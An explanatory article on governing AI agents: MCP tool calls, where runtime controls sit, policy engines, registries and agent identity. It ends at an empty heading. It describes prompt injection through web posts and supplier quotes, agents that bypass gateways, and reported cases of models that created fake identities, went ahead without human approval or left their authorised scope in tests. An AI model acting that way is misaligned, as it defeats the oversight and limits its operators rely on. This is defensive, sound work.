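# Agent governance platforms and runtime controls for autonomous AI systems

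## How AI agents act and where a control can be placed

Agent governance platforms are commercial or open-source software tools that organisations use to keep a list of their AI agents, decide which of the agents' actions may run, record what the agents did, and stop them when something goes wrong. An AI agent is a system in which an AI model chooses and carries out steps towards a goal by calling other software. Agents already book travel, change customer records, and write and run code. A chatbot's wrong answer usually does damage only when a person acts on it, whereas an agent may take a wrong step before anyone reads about it.

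### Models, harnesses and tools

The model inside an agent is usually a large language model, a program that takes in text and returns text. By itself it changes nothing in the outside world. When an agent alters a database or sends an email, other software has read the model's output and acted on it. Engineers call this software the harness. It passes the model its inputs, carries out its tool calls and returns the results. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats an agent as the model and the harness working together, so any test of an agent tests both.

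Liu (2026), in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, distinguishes agents from the older "agentic workflow", where a developer writes out the sequence of steps and the model fills in some of them. In an agent, the model chooses the sequence, and the developer only sets the conditions under which it may do so. Whoever approves the system can review a workflow's steps in advance, but not an agent's, because the model does not choose them until it starts working.

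A tool is an outside operation that the harness offers to the model, such as a database query, an email or a payment. A tool call is the agent's request to run one. Developers can connect each tool by hand, but many now use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024 as a standard way to connect agents to tools (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). The project's own release post reports nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Under the protocol, a program called a server offers tools, and a client on the agent's side requests the list and later sends the calls. Each tool has a name, a plain-language description and a schema, which formally specifies the arguments it accepts. The model chooses tools largely by their descriptions.

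### The purchasing agent

One example will serve throughout. Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, works through a hypothetical purchasing agent that searches the catalogues of approved suppliers, looks up contract data, compares quotes, drafts purchase orders and sends requests for approval. The organisation that runs it sets five requirements:

- Only approved suppliers may receive orders.
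- A person must approve any purchase above EUR 5,000.
- The agent may reach only the systems that it needs for purchasing.
- Its ranking of suppliers should be fair, explainable and open to challenge.
- The organisation must be able to trace and replay every action that changes something.

Koch describes the EUR 5,000 threshold as illustrative, and no standard prescribes it.

### The path of one tool call

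Suppose an employee asks this agent for forty monitors for a new office. The harness has already retrieved a list of available tools from the purchasing system's server, including, say, a supplier search and a tool for drafting orders. It now combines the employee's request, the agent's standing instructions and the tool descriptions into one text and sends it to the model.

After a few rounds of searching and comparing, the model proposes calling the order-drafting tool, with a supplier number, a quantity and a price as arguments. This proposal is structured text and has not yet affected any order. Every control outside the model depends on the proposal being separate from its execution.

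The harness checks the proposal against its permission settings and may show it to the employee. The current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), recommends that a person always be able to deny a call, but it leaves the interface design to the application's developer. If the call passes, the client sends it towards the server. An organisation can route the call through a gateway, a checkpoint on the network path between agents and their tools, which forwards or rejects it. The server then checks the arguments and credentials, writes the draft order into the purchasing system and returns a result, such as an order number. The harness adds the result to the history and calls the model again. The cycle repeats until the task is finished or the harness reaches a limit on the number of rounds.

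An agent may keep working after a control blocks one of its tool calls. The Model Context Protocol specification advises clients to pass a tool's error messages to the model so that it can correct itself and try again, and a blocked call may well be reported to the model in the same way. The agent may then fix a mistyped date, or it may look for another way to reach the same goal. The agent's final message does not prove that it succeeded. In an example from Anthropic, an agent reports that it has booked a flight, but the real outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

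MCP does not provide a checkpoint where the agent's own organisation can evaluate policy before a call runs. The specification requires servers to enforce access controls, but anyone can host a server, and its operator, who controls those checks, may not know what the purchasing department allows. In an April 2026 developer post, Microsoft objected more broadly that MCP has no built-in point for evaluating policy before a call runs. Microsoft has an interest in this claim because it publishes a toolkit meant to fill that gap. The organisation has to add its own checkpoint, and can do so in several places.

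### Five places for a control

Controls can sit in the model, the harness, the gateway, the tool with its access system, or the surrounding computing environment. A control's location determines what information it can use and what it can block.

The model has the most information about the task, because its input contains the employee's request, the standing instructions, the tool descriptions and the results so far. Training or instructions can make it less likely to propose a harmful step, which prevents the step before any other software is involved. This can't be guaranteed, because the input also contains whatever a supplier wrote in a quote, and the model may follow that text instead of the organisation's instructions.

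In the harness, a control has access to nearly the same material plus the exact call, and it runs as ordinary code regardless of what the model intended. Koch places most runtime checks here, where the harness dispatches tool calls, because an action can still be inspected before it has any outside effect. Many harnesses offer hooks, which are small programs that run automatically before or after a tool call. Liu calls them the main mechanism by which institutions attach their own policy to an agent. A hook can block the order, strip personal data from it or demand a second signature. But a harness control governs only the agents that run on that harness, so a company with agents from five suppliers may have five sets of controls to maintain. If a supplier hosts the harness, the customer can set only what the supplier exposes. Liu found that agent systems differ most in ways an outsider cannot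 observe, such as how many permission checks each call passes through.

A gateway can cover agents from many suppliers at once because it works on the messages they send rather than inside each agent. The Model Context Protocol release of July 2026 made this easier by requiring calls sent over the web to name the tool in a header, a short label at the front of the message. A gateway can now authorise or refuse a call by tool without reading the rest of the message. Checking an amount takes more work because the gateway has to read the message body, unless the tool's developer has marked the amount for copying into a header. The specification permits this for whole numbers and text but not for decimals. The release also removed sessions, so each request stands alone and a gateway must keep its own record of calls to judge them as a series. It normally has no access to the conversation behind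 a call. A harness can also start a tool on its own machine or run a command directly, and a gateway cannot stop these calls because they never cross the network.

The tool and its access system come last on the path, so a check inside the purchasing system applies to every call to it, including one that arrives by a route nobody foresaw. The system also holds the relevant records, such as whether a supplier is still approved and what the department has already spent. The MCP specification requires servers to validate inputs, enforce access controls, limit the rate of calls and sanitize outputs. However, the purchasing system does not have the employee's original request. If the agent signs in with the employee's account, the system also cannot distinguish the agent from the employee, which is one reason ordinary access management suits agents poorly.

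The last place for a control is the computing environment, meaning the machines, operating systems, networks and cloud accounts on which the agent runs. Controls here can cut off a network connection, deny access to a file or end a whole process. A sandbox, for example, is an isolated workspace from which a program can reach only what its operator has opened. These controls still work when the agent writes and runs a program that isn't on any list of tools. They are coarse, however, because an encrypted connection to the purchasing system looks much the same from outside whether it carries an order for EUR 50 or EUR 50,000.

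### Deciding and enforcing

Any place outside the model can hold an action back, but a separate program often decides whether to do so. Computer security has established terms for these two roles. *Glossary*, a companion to a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines the policy engine as the component that decides whether to grant, deny or revoke access, and the policy enforcement point as the component that applies the decision when a request comes in. For agents, the policy engine decides by comparing a proposed action with rules, usually written in a dedicated policy language. The action waits for that decision at the enforcement point, which can be, for example, a gateway or a hook in the harness.

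To enforce a rule that only approved suppliers may receive orders, the gateway holds the call and sends its details to the policy engine. Those details include a supplier number but not whether the supplier is approved, so the engine also needs the current list of approved suppliers. NIST calls the component that provides such facts the policy information point. The gateway then forwards or rejects the call based on the engine's answer. Koch also allows for controls that delay the action, pass it to a person or rewrite it.

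Policy engines and enforcement points fail in different ways. A correct rule about suppliers has no effect on an order that reaches the purchasing system by a path without an enforcement point. Even when enforcement points cover every path, they may apply an incorrect rule or check orders against an outdated supplier list. A vendor's claim that its engine evaluates every action therefore depends on the coverage of the enforcement points, which a buyer has to check separately.

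### The risks that the controls are meant to meet

The most widely used list of what can go wrong comes from OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit body known for its rankings of common software weaknesses. It published the Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. The launch post, by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, names these ten risks:

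1. Agent goal hijack: hidden instructions in something the agent reads turn it to another purpose.
2. Tool misuse: the agent uses a legitimate tool in a harmful way.
3. Identity and privilege abuse: leaked or excessive credentials let the agent act beyond its remit.
4. Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities: a tool, plug-in or other component that the agent loads turns out to be malicious or tampered with.
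5. Unexpected code execution: ordinary text ends up as a program that runs on a machine.
6. Memory and context poisoning: false material in the agent's stored memory distorts its later behaviour.
7. Insecure inter-agent communication: forged messages mislead agents that work together.
8. Cascading failures: one error spreads through connected automated systems and grows.
9. Human-agent trust exploitation: a polished explanation persuades a person to approve something harmful.
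10. Rogue agents: the agent departs from its task, conceals what it does or acts on its own account.

The list is based on expert judgement. OWASP (2025) credits more than 100 contributors, including security and AI companies, some of which sell defences against these risks. The launch post presents all ten risks as lived experience but names an incident for only six, and it gives no figures for how often any of them occurs, so the list is more useful as a checklist than as a measure of danger.

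Comparing the list with the five places also suggests that no single control is enough. False material can remain in an agent's memory without ever passing through a gateway. The ninth risk arises when a person reads the agent's explanation, and even a flawless policy engine will record the resulting approval as valid.

### Before, during and after

Koch distinguishes controls that designers build in beforehand, controls that intervene while the agent runs and evidence that people review later. Agent governance tools follow roughly the same three stages. Before deployment, an organisation uses them to find its agents, give each one an owner and an identity, and decide which tools and data it may use. While an agent is running, the governance tools apply runtime controls, which are checks and limits that allow a call, block it or refer it to a person. After an incident, staff use the governance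 tools to stop the agent, reconstruct what it did from the records and repair what they can.

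## How controlling actions differs from making the model safe

An organisation that wants to keep its purchasing agent away from unapproved suppliers can choose a model that tends to respect such limits and write the rule into the agent's standing instructions. It can also have a gateway reject orders to those suppliers after the model proposes them.

Model-level safety makes a model less likely to choose harmful actions, through training, instructions or built-in refusals. Action control allows, blocks or changes an agent's actions from outside the model, without relying on the model to comply. A rule in the agent's standing instructions counts as model-level safety, even if the customer wrote it, because it has no effect unless the model follows it. The same rule counts as action control if a gateway enforces it.

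| | Model-level safety | Action control |
|---|---|---|
| What it acts on | The model's choice of what to propose | The proposed tool call |
| When it acts | While the model is producing its output | After the proposal and before the tool runs |
| What it can guarantee | Nothing about a single case; tests only estimate how often the model goes wrong | A forbidden call does not run, if it reaches an enforcement point with a correct rule and correct facts |
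| How it fails | The model misjudges, or follows instructions that someone planted in its input | A harmful call satisfies the rules, or takes a path with no enforcement point |

Testing a model gives a rate, such as the share of trials in which it proposed a forbidden order. That rate may not hold for inputs unlike those in the test, and even a very low rate doesn't show whether the next order will be a bad one. A written rule applies to every call that reaches the enforcement point, and a call it denies does not run, however the model behaves. The rule doesn't ensure that the calls it allows have good results. For example, an organisation can be sure that no order went to an unapproved supplier without knowing whether any of the orders made sense. If a classifier makes the decision instead of a written rule, whether a forbidden call is blocked is again a matter of error rates.

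### The case for control outside the model

The strongest published statement of this case is AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, from the security blog of Amazon's cloud-computing business. (Cedar is a language for writing access rules.) Its example is a customer service agent for an online shop, which might pay refunds above the shop's limit, discount products that the shop excludes from offers, or look up one customer's data while serving another. The argument rests on three premises:

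1. Nobody can rely on a model to enforce its own limits.
2. An agent's consequential effects pass through actions that other software can intercept.
3. People can describe the permitted actions in advance.

AWS gives two reasons why models are unreliable. A model can produce a harmful action by mistake and with complete confidence. It also doesn't robustly separate commands from data, since both reach it as text, so an attacker can plant commands in a web page or a tool's response (prompt injection). Pupneja's *Separating Control and Data Planes for Safe Agentic Browsing* identifies the same problem in agents built into web browsers and cites a case in which hidden text in a Reddit post made one hand over two-factor authentication codes. AWS concludes that security engineers must treat the model as an untrusted actor and can't rely on its plan to enforce the limits on that plan.

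Controlling an agent's actions assumes that they can be intercepted. AWS does this with a checkpoint between a proposed tool call and its execution, which blocks every call unless a policy allows it under stated conditions. The approach also assumes that policies can describe the actions they govern. AWS leaves this mostly implicit, but concedes that the approach scales only if the policies are easier to reason about than the agent's behaviour.

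AWS also considers the alternatives. Fixing every step in advance removes uncertainty but defeats the purpose of using an agent. Asking a person to approve each step takes away the agent's autonomy and tires the approver. Checks written into each tool's code are more reliable than instructions to the model, but they are hard to audit when scattered across many services. A central checkpoint keeps the rules in one place, where an auditor can examine them without reading the application's code.

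AWS sells a checkpoint that, by its own account, covers only the tool traffic that customers route through its gateway. An agent that can run commands on its own machine may have ways to act that bypass the gateway, so AWS overstates the protection when it describes a single checkpoint that the model cannot circumvent.

### How well models keep to their limits

In April 2026, Microsoft published an internal evaluation of safety instructions in the post that introduced its Agent Governance Toolkit, an open-source package of agent controls. The instructions in the prompt were the only safeguard, so preventing violations depended entirely on the model following them. The evaluation used 60 prompts, 45 adversarial and 15 valid, and Microsoft reported a violation rate of 26.67%.

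The instructions failed on 12 of the 45 malicious prompts and held on the other 33. Microsoft's figure of 26.67% could also mean 16 of all 60 prompts, but Microsoft describes it as more than one in four adversarial scenarios succeeding, which points to 45. *Agent Control Plane* (2025), an earlier open-source project, confirms this. It comes from the GitHub account of Imran Siddique, whom Microsoft names as a member of the toolkit's team, and its documentation describes a test with the same numbers of prompts and the same result. In that test, the developers counted violations on the 45 malicious prompts and, separately, wrongly refused requests on the 15 valid ones.

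The attacks came in three groups of 15: direct attempts at forbidden operations such as system commands, instructions meant to override the agent's rules, and social engineering. These 45 prompts are a small set and not a random sample of all attacks. Even if they were random, the 95% interval would run from about 16% to 41%. The project's documentation doesn't name the model behind the baseline figure. It also reports that the developers' own product had no violations and wrongly refused no requests on the same 60 prompts, but this result means little until someone else writes the attacks. Microsoft's *Governance Overhead Benchmark* (2026) measures only how much time the controls add (about 0.07 milliseconds for a typical action), so it doesn't help here. The test shows that instructions sometimes fail under attack but gives a poor estimate of how often.

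A far larger exercise supports the same conclusion. *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a month in which members of the public tried to make agents break their policies. More than 2 million attempts produced about 60,000 violations, a rate of only a few per cent, but every agent failed, regardless of the model it used or the policy under attack. The participants were looking for weaknesses, so the rate doesn't predict how often agents would break policies in normal use, but an attacker can keep trying until one attempt succeeds.

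Agents also break limits when nobody is attacking them. The Singapore AI Safety Institute and Korea AI Safety Institute (2026) jointly tested three agents on 12 realistic tasks, in areas such as customer support and office work, with simulated users who made only benign requests. They checked whether the agents leaked sensitive data, for instance by failing to recognise that it was sensitive or to consider who would read the answer. None of the agents was both correct and safe throughout. *How agents fail*, a LessWrong forum post, reports a similar result from a much smaller test of two models. Both handled planted instructions well but leaked secret access keys while writing ordinary documentation.

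Evidence on the newest models is mixed. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and reports in its system card that the model stays within its authorised scope better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI acknowledges that evaluation awareness limits these findings, since a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

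Socket, a company that sells software security, reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that the same system card, however, describes independent evaluations in which Astra attempted simulated supply chain attacks. Such attacks reach their victims through software the victims depend on. Astra created fake identities, and it sometimes asked for permission, received no human approval and went ahead anyway.

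The two sets of results don't necessarily contradict each other. OpenAI's simulation compared how often two models misbehaved in coding work. A model can misbehave less often than its predecessor and still do something serious in another setting, so people deciding what to let an agent do can't rely on a lower rate to rule out serious misbehaviour.

An evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, led to one of the 2026 breaches after relying mainly on written instructions to limit what agents did. According to OpenAI, the task prompt told agents which networks they could attack and named several systems as out of scope. To measure the agents' full ability, UK AISI had given them live internet access and switched off the OpenAI model's filters for dangerous cyber requests. Some agents, including ones running on GPT-5.6 Sol, went outside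 the boundary. SecurityBrief UK reports that the institute is now adding real-time monitoring and reviewing its tests so that containment doesn't depend on the model's choices.

This evidence supports the premise about models only where a single failure would be unacceptable. In those cases, an organisation shouldn't rely on the model to enforce the limit. Training and instructions are still useful, since they stopped nearly three-quarters of the attacks in Microsoft's test with no other safeguard in place.

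### Actions that satisfy every rule

The other two premises hold better for an order to an unapproved supplier than for other harms, because the order has to pass through a tool call and a one-line rule can prohibit it.

Suppose an approved supplier hides an instruction in its quote telling any AI reader to rank it first. The purchasing agent follows the instruction and orders forty monitors at EUR 120 each, although another approved supplier offered the same model at EUR 105. The order comes to EUR 4,800, below the threshold for human approval. The gateway can intercept the call but has no grounds to refuse it, because the call's arguments don't include the agent's reason for choosing that supplier. The organisation overpays by EUR 600. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* acknowledges that the company's toolkit doesn't detect planted instructions that corrupt an agent's reasoning.

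The rules still limit the damage, since the same trick could not have sent the money to an unknown company or bought EUR 50,000 worth of monitors without approval. The organisation could also tighten them by requiring three quotes for each order. Whether that works depends on where the gateway gets its information. AWS distinguishes between a customer's tier, which arrives in a signed credential that the model can't alter, and an order quantity, which the model itself supplies. If the agent only fills in a field stating that it compared three quotes, the gateway is relying on the model's own claim. A policy engine can get independent evidence by fetching the quotes from the purchasing system, but someone has to build that connection for each such rule.

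False content in a permitted email is harder to catch. The purchasing agent, which is allowed to email suppliers for quotes, may tell one of them that the company accepts an 8% price increase when nobody has agreed to it. A rule can check the recipient and search the text for forbidden patterns, such as bank details. To reject this message, it would also need to establish what the email means and whether the company has agreed to the increase, and no list of permitted tools contains that information. According to Microsoft's documentation, the toolkit can forbid a tool but doesn't detect an invented statement inside a call to a permitted one. A company could limit false statements to a few fields by making the agent use fixed templates, but it would lose much of the benefit of having a model write the emails.

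Advice can cause harm without any tool call. Suppose an employee asks the agent whether the company can cancel a supply contract without a penalty. The agent misreads the contract and says yes, and the employee cancels it under her own authority. The agent only read a document it was allowed to read and wrote a reply, while the employee took the consequential action. The premise about interception is therefore false here if "actions" means tool calls. Counting the reply as an action would make the premise true, since the harness can also hold back replies. But the checkpoint would then have to judge whether legal advice is correct, and the argument was meant to avoid relying on that kind of judgement.

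The permitted use of some tools is easier to define than that of others. An order-drafting tool takes a supplier number, a quantity and a price, each of which can be limited. A command line accepts any program the agent can write. It is simple to block or allow the command line entirely, but no one can write a rule that allows every harmless program and blocks every harmful one. Sequences of calls raise a similar problem, because several permitted calls can together cause harm.

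So the argument from AWS is sound for limits that a rule can state in terms of the call and facts from a trustworthy source. These include spending caps, lists of recipients and bans on particular tools. Requirements for honesty, fairness and good advice mostly can't be stated that way.

### What judgement inside the model adds

Defenders of model-level safety can argue that, in these cases, a model with good judgement may notice the odd instruction in a quote and ignore it, or notice that nobody has approved the price increase, even if no one foresaw either situation. PolicyLayer, a company that sells written rules for agents, concedes that such rules can't catch novel attacks. In an example from Microsoft, a policy approves a warehouse robot's move to a location where a person is standing, because the toolkit has no information about physical space. A model that receives the robot's camera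 images could notice the person and hold back.

A more capable model does not necessarily have better judgement. In *How agents fail*, the mistakes clustered in situations where the agent had to use judgement about information, and in one case the more capable model made a security problem worse by being too helpful. The author detected violations by searching the agents' tool calls for text patterns, so an outside filter using the same patterns could have caught those leaks, but not a secret with no recognisable form, such as an unannounced merger. For such secrets, the model's discretion may be the only protection before the information leaves.

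A model inclined towards harmful actions is more likely to get one past any outside control, because it makes more attempts. Suppose a control misses 1% of the harmful actions that reach it, and each attempt has the same independent chance of getting through. If the model makes *n* attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 10% for 10 attempts and 63% for 100. A written rule gives the same answer to an identical call every time, so these figures apply only to attempts that differ. But an agent that receives an error message after each refusal can use it to adjust the next attempt, which may raise its chance of success. Training that reduces the number of harmful attempts therefore protects the organisation even if the outside control stays the same.

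Staff also have to deal with the blocked actions. They can look into each case if an agent proposes a forbidden action once a month, but if it does so hundreds of times a day, they are likely to stop reading the alerts or to loosen the rules so that work can continue.

Controls on actions can also compensate for flaws in the model. A spending cap, for example, limits how much money a mistaken or manipulated model can spend, which lets an organisation use a model whose judgement is good but imperfect. But if an agent has no tools that change anything, almost all the protection has to come from the model and the people who read its answers.

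### How developers combine the layers

Model developers and suppliers of controls both recommend several layers of protection, but they differ in how much they rely on the model itself. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra calls model alignment, meaning making a model's aims and behaviour match what people intend, the "primary lever". OpenAI is also broadly deploying monitoring for misaligned behaviour, and it uses classifiers to block dangerous cyber requests. AWS starts by distrusting the model and presents its gateway as part of a defence in depth.

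Some of this difference comes from what each company or its customers can change. OpenAI trains the model but can't foresee every tool a customer will connect to it, so it has to improve the model's general behaviour. A customer of AWS usually can't retrain the model but does decide which tools it may call. Each company also emphasises the part it supplies, which suits its commercial interest.

Microsoft's documentation for the Agent Governance Toolkit recommends four layers for a system in live use:

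- a model safety layer, which filters inputs and outputs for such things as invented facts and toxic content;
- the toolkit itself, which stops unauthorised actions;
- the application's own code, which catches errors specific to the business, such as an impossible delivery date;
- the infrastructure, meaning containers, network rules and access permissions, which stops attempts to escape.

Microsoft divides its own products the same way. Its Agent Framework, a kit for building agents, handles the safety of what goes into and comes out of the model, and the toolkit governs what the agent does. The name "model safety layer" can mislead, because the products Microsoft lists under it, Azure AI Content Safety and Llama Guard, are filters that run beside the agent's model and leave it unchanged. A company could install all four layers around a badly trained model, but the filters would not be a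 substitute for choosing a better one.

Research has concentrated on making the model safe. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* reports an audit of 28,560 papers accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences between 2023 and 2025, which found 8 to 12 times as much work on safety during training as on safety in deployment. The ratio is rough because the audit relied on titles alone and security researchers often publish elsewhere. The imbalance may still help explain why so much of the evidence on outside controls comes from the companies that sell them.

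Different layers handle Koch's five requirements for the purchasing agent. Written rules can enforce the list of approved suppliers and the EUR 5,000 threshold, while access permissions and network limits confine the agent to the systems it needs. The harness or the gateway must record the agent's actions, because the model's own account of its work may be wrong. The model compares suppliers before any order exists, so a rule can require the agent to obtain several quotes, but fair ranking depends on the model and on the people who later review its choices.

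## Before deployment: inventory, ownership, identity and approval

A gateway can block the purchasing agent's orders to unapproved suppliers only if somebody has routed the agent through it, and a policy engine can apply the right rules only if it can tell which agent is calling. Organisations try to settle both points before deployment by registering their agents. Registration covers four separate facts:

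- that the agent exists;
- who answers for it;
- how it proves what it is;
- for whom it may act.

The form in *Add AI agents manually*, from Okta, which sells software for managing sign-ins and access, has nearly the same sections. Customers enter an agent's name and description, its owners, how it identifies itself, and the users and programs it may serve.

Any of these facts can hold without the others. A company may list the purchasing agent under an employee who left in the spring, so nobody answers for it. The agent may hold a valid credential that proves which program is calling, while no record links its order for forty monitors to the employee who asked for them. Or an employee may give an agent her own password, which lets it act for her even though the company doesn't know the agent exists.

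Agents are easy to miscount. According to Microsoft's documentation for Entra, its identity service, agents under development in one Microsoft Foundry project share a single identity, and each gets its own only when its developer publishes it. A list of identities would therefore show a project's ten unpublished agents as one. A purchasing agent that starts a new copy for every request can be overcounted, since it may produce hundreds of copies a day. A registry is easier to use if it lists that kind of agent once and links the copies to it.

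### How products find agents

The simplest registry is one that people fill in themselves. AWS Agent Registry, which AWS (2026) released for general use on 31 August, is a searchable catalogue of agents and tools. According to AWS, a publisher submits a record and a curator approves or rejects it. AWS promotes the catalogue largely as a way for teams to reuse each other's work. This gives a team a reason to register an agent it wants colleagues to use, but someone who built an agent for their own paperwork has no such reason.

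Connectors, which sign in to a platform where agents run and copy its list of them, depend less on volunteers. The AWS registry can automatically detect agents on AgentCore, Amazon's service for running them, and Microsoft has previewed a connection that copies agents from AWS and Google Cloud into Agent 365, its product for managing agents. Okta's *Add and register AI agents* covers similar imports from other companies' platforms. But a connector finds only agents on a supported platform, in an account that somebody has connected, so it misses a script on an ordinary server that sends prompts straight to a model supplier.

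Montenegro (2026), an analyst at the Futurum Group, expects these gaps to last. In *The Hard(er) Challenge in Agent Governance Is Authorization*, he argues that cloud companies won't let a competitor's product manage the agents on their platforms, because owning the catalogue helps them keep customers. Microsoft's connection to two competitors is some evidence against this. Montenegro calls Microsoft the most credible exception but doubts it will govern other companies' agents on terms that suit those companies.

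Monitoring can find agents that nobody declared. Okta's *Manage AI agents* describes an Okta browser plug-in that watches for new OAuth grants. (OAuth is a standard that lets a person give one program access to their account with another without sharing a password.) The plug-in works only in company-managed browsers, and it can't detect an employee pasting an access key into a script, because that creates no OAuth grant.

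Monitoring software on a device can find programs that never touch a managed cloud service. Microsoft (2026) announced such a feature in May, when it released Agent 365, but its documentation of the public preview listed just one detectable agent, OpenClaw, and only on managed Windows devices. Monitoring network traffic to model suppliers covers more machines. It shows that a program is using a model, but it can't easily show whether that program is an agent, and it misses models that run on the company's own hardware.

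### The agents missing from the list

In *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime*, Oswal and Cadeddu (2026) argue that a control system that governs only the agents registered with it misses the ones that matter most. Both work at Aurite AI, which is building such a system. Their paper says the system needs five functions: discovery, identity, governance (deciding whether an action may run), attestation (a record that outsiders can check) and supply chain (identifying the agent's components). Identity, governance and attestation depend on the agent's participation, because the system can authenticate only agents that present themselves, rule only on requests it receives and record only actions that pass through it. An agent that bypasses the system, for example by connecting directly to purchasing software, escapes all three.

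People who skip registration have probably skipped the security review too. Slow registration makes this worse, because staff will run agents outside the controls to avoid the wait. However, Oswal and Cadeddu have no data on unregistered agents. A forgotten agent that summarises public news can also do less harm than a registered one that pays invoices. The riskiest agents have broad access and no oversight, and a list that depends on their owners' cooperation can easily miss them.

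Comparing several incomplete lists works better than trusting one. Oswal and Cadeddu suggest collecting the code that builds agents, the deployments that run them and the credentials issued to them, then investigating any mismatches. A credential used to sign in to the purchasing system every night needs an explanation if it matches no known code, while code for an agent that nobody deployed is no cause for concern. The method is still largely a proposal. Oswal and Cadeddu say their code scanner is a tested library that no part of the running product uses.

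When a connected agent requests an operation that nobody has defined, their running product refuses the request but records the names of the operation and its parameters. It doesn't store the parameters' values because nobody has yet decided which are safe to keep. It keeps only one row for each type of action, since an agent that keeps retrying a refused call could otherwise fill the table. Staff can use these records to spot new behaviour by agents they already know, but not to find unconnected agents.

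No scan can establish that an inventory is complete. A dashboard with 400 registered agents looks the same whether 20 or 2,000 are missing, and a scan that finds nothing new may have stopped working. Oswal and Cadeddu report that one of their components, meant to verify records, checked nothing for fifty days while its status read "ready". Montenegro recommends that organisations aim to keep reducing the ungoverned share of their agents and name someone responsible for those that remain ungoverned.

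### Listing an agent's components

A registry entry may not list an agent's components. Software suppliers already use bills of materials, which list a program's components so that customers can check them for known flaws. An agent needs a longer list, because text can change its behaviour as much as code can. Oswal and Cadeddu include the model, the prompt template and the tool descriptions alongside code libraries and machine images. Frontier's *Your AI Policy Can't Stop an Agent* (2026), a market report by Dion Hinchcliffe, adds the sources the agent retrieves information from.

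For the purchasing agent, a useful list would contain at least:

- the model's supplier, name and exact version;
- the standing instructions, with the date and author of the last change;
- the tools for searching suppliers, drafting orders and sending email, with the full text of each description;
- the supplier catalogues, the contract database and the list of approved suppliers;
- the harness and the code libraries that it uses.

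Suppose the operator of the supplier search adds a sentence to its description: "The first result is usually the best value." The agent may begin to favour whichever supplier comes first, even though the company's own code hasn't changed and a conventional scanner would find nothing wrong. The company can detect the edit by storing a hash of each description, a short code that changes whenever the text does, but someone still has to judge whether the new wording matters.

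A company that buys a finished agent usually can't compile this list itself. Montenegro notes that the market has no agent bill of materials in which a supplier could disclose what its agent can do. A supplier whose agent is narrowly limited therefore has trouble distinguishing itself from one that only claims this. Hosted models cause a related difficulty because the supplier can route calls to a different model under the same name.

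### Why accounts for people and services fit badly

Companies already have systems that control who may use what. These systems manage accounts for people, who join, change jobs and leave, and for services, which are programs that engineers set up once and run for months. Oswal and Cadeddu identify three ways agents differ from both people and services.

Agents are short-lived. A copy of the purchasing agent may exist for a single request, so people can't keep up if they have to register each copy beforehand.

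Agents also choose their own actions, so people writing access rules can't list every call in advance the way they could for a service by reading its code.

Finally, organisations discover agents rather than set them up, because anyone who can call a model from a program can create one without the onboarding step that user and service accounts depend on.

Letting an agent use a person's account is a common workaround, but it hides whether the agent or the person acted. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) proposes an authorisation framework that requires agents to have their own identities and not impersonate users.

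The short life of agents is probably the easiest of the three problems to solve. Much cloud software also runs for only minutes, and workload identity systems issue credentials to it automatically. Oswal and Cadeddu concede that these systems suit agents far better than accounts designed for people, and they build on one. The choice of actions is a harder problem, but how hard depends on the agent. The purchasing agent has a fixed set of tools, so it chooses only the arguments and order of its calls. Montenegro also notes that many agents in use today follow largely predictable steps, and that the older ways of assigning responsibility mostly still work for them.

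### Giving the purchasing agent an identity

When the purchasing agent starts, something other than the agent has to confirm its identity. In Oswal and Cadeddu's design, the platform checks properties that the agent can't choose for itself, such as where it runs and under which service account, and then issues a credential that lasts for minutes. The agent proves its identity with this credential while setting up an encrypted connection, because it could give any name in an ordinary message. Each agent needs a small helper program beside it to obtain and renew the credential, and Oswal and Cadeddu call this requirement the largest obstacle to adoption they have met.

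The credential identifies the agent but not the employee who wants the monitors. Microsoft's *Agent OAuth flows* describes how to link the two:

1. The employee signs in to the purchasing application, which receives a token, a signed statement of who she is and which service may accept it.
2. The application passes her token to the agent's service.
3. The service presents its own credential and obtains a second token for this particular agent.
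4. The agent submits both tokens to Microsoft's identity service.
5. The identity service checks that the tokens belong together and issues a third, which the agent can use at the system it needs, such as the contract database.

The contract database then has to check two sets of permissions. *Overlaying Governance* holds that every action must be checked against both the agent's own identity and the authority it inherits. One simple way to do this is to allow only the actions open to both the agent and the employee, or *A* ∩ *U*, where *A* is the set of actions open to the agent and *U* is the set open to the employee. An employee who may read payroll data can't use the purchasing agent to fetch it, because payroll lies outside *A*. And if she may read only her own department's contracts, the agent can't fetch other departments' contracts for her, even if it has access to them.

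In Microsoft's design, an administrator approves permissions in advance on a shared template, and the agents made from it inherit them. The user never sees a consent prompt from the individual agent. Her sign-in shows that she is using the agent, but the administrator has already decided what it may do with her access.

If the purchasing agent hands the comparison of three quotes to a sub-agent, the sub-agent's token should allow it only to read those quotes, not to send email or draft orders. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) reviews several ways of doing this, including CAPMAS, which uses tokens called Macaroons. Any holder of a Macaroon can add restrictions to it, but later holders cannot remove them. The purchasing agent can therefore give the sub-agent a more restricted token without going back to the issuer. Okta's system issues a new token for each connection and records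 the chain of agents in it, so that staff can later see which agent started the request (Okta, *Agent-to-agent connections*).

Spending limits on individual tokens don't limit total spending across them. If the department has EUR 8,000 left and two sub-agents check the balance at the same moment, each may draft an order for EUR 4,800, and together they overspend by EUR 1,600. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes a protocol that reserves the amount in one indivisible step before it issues a credential for a single transaction. The second sub-agent would then find only EUR 3,200 available.

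### An email credential that outlives its task

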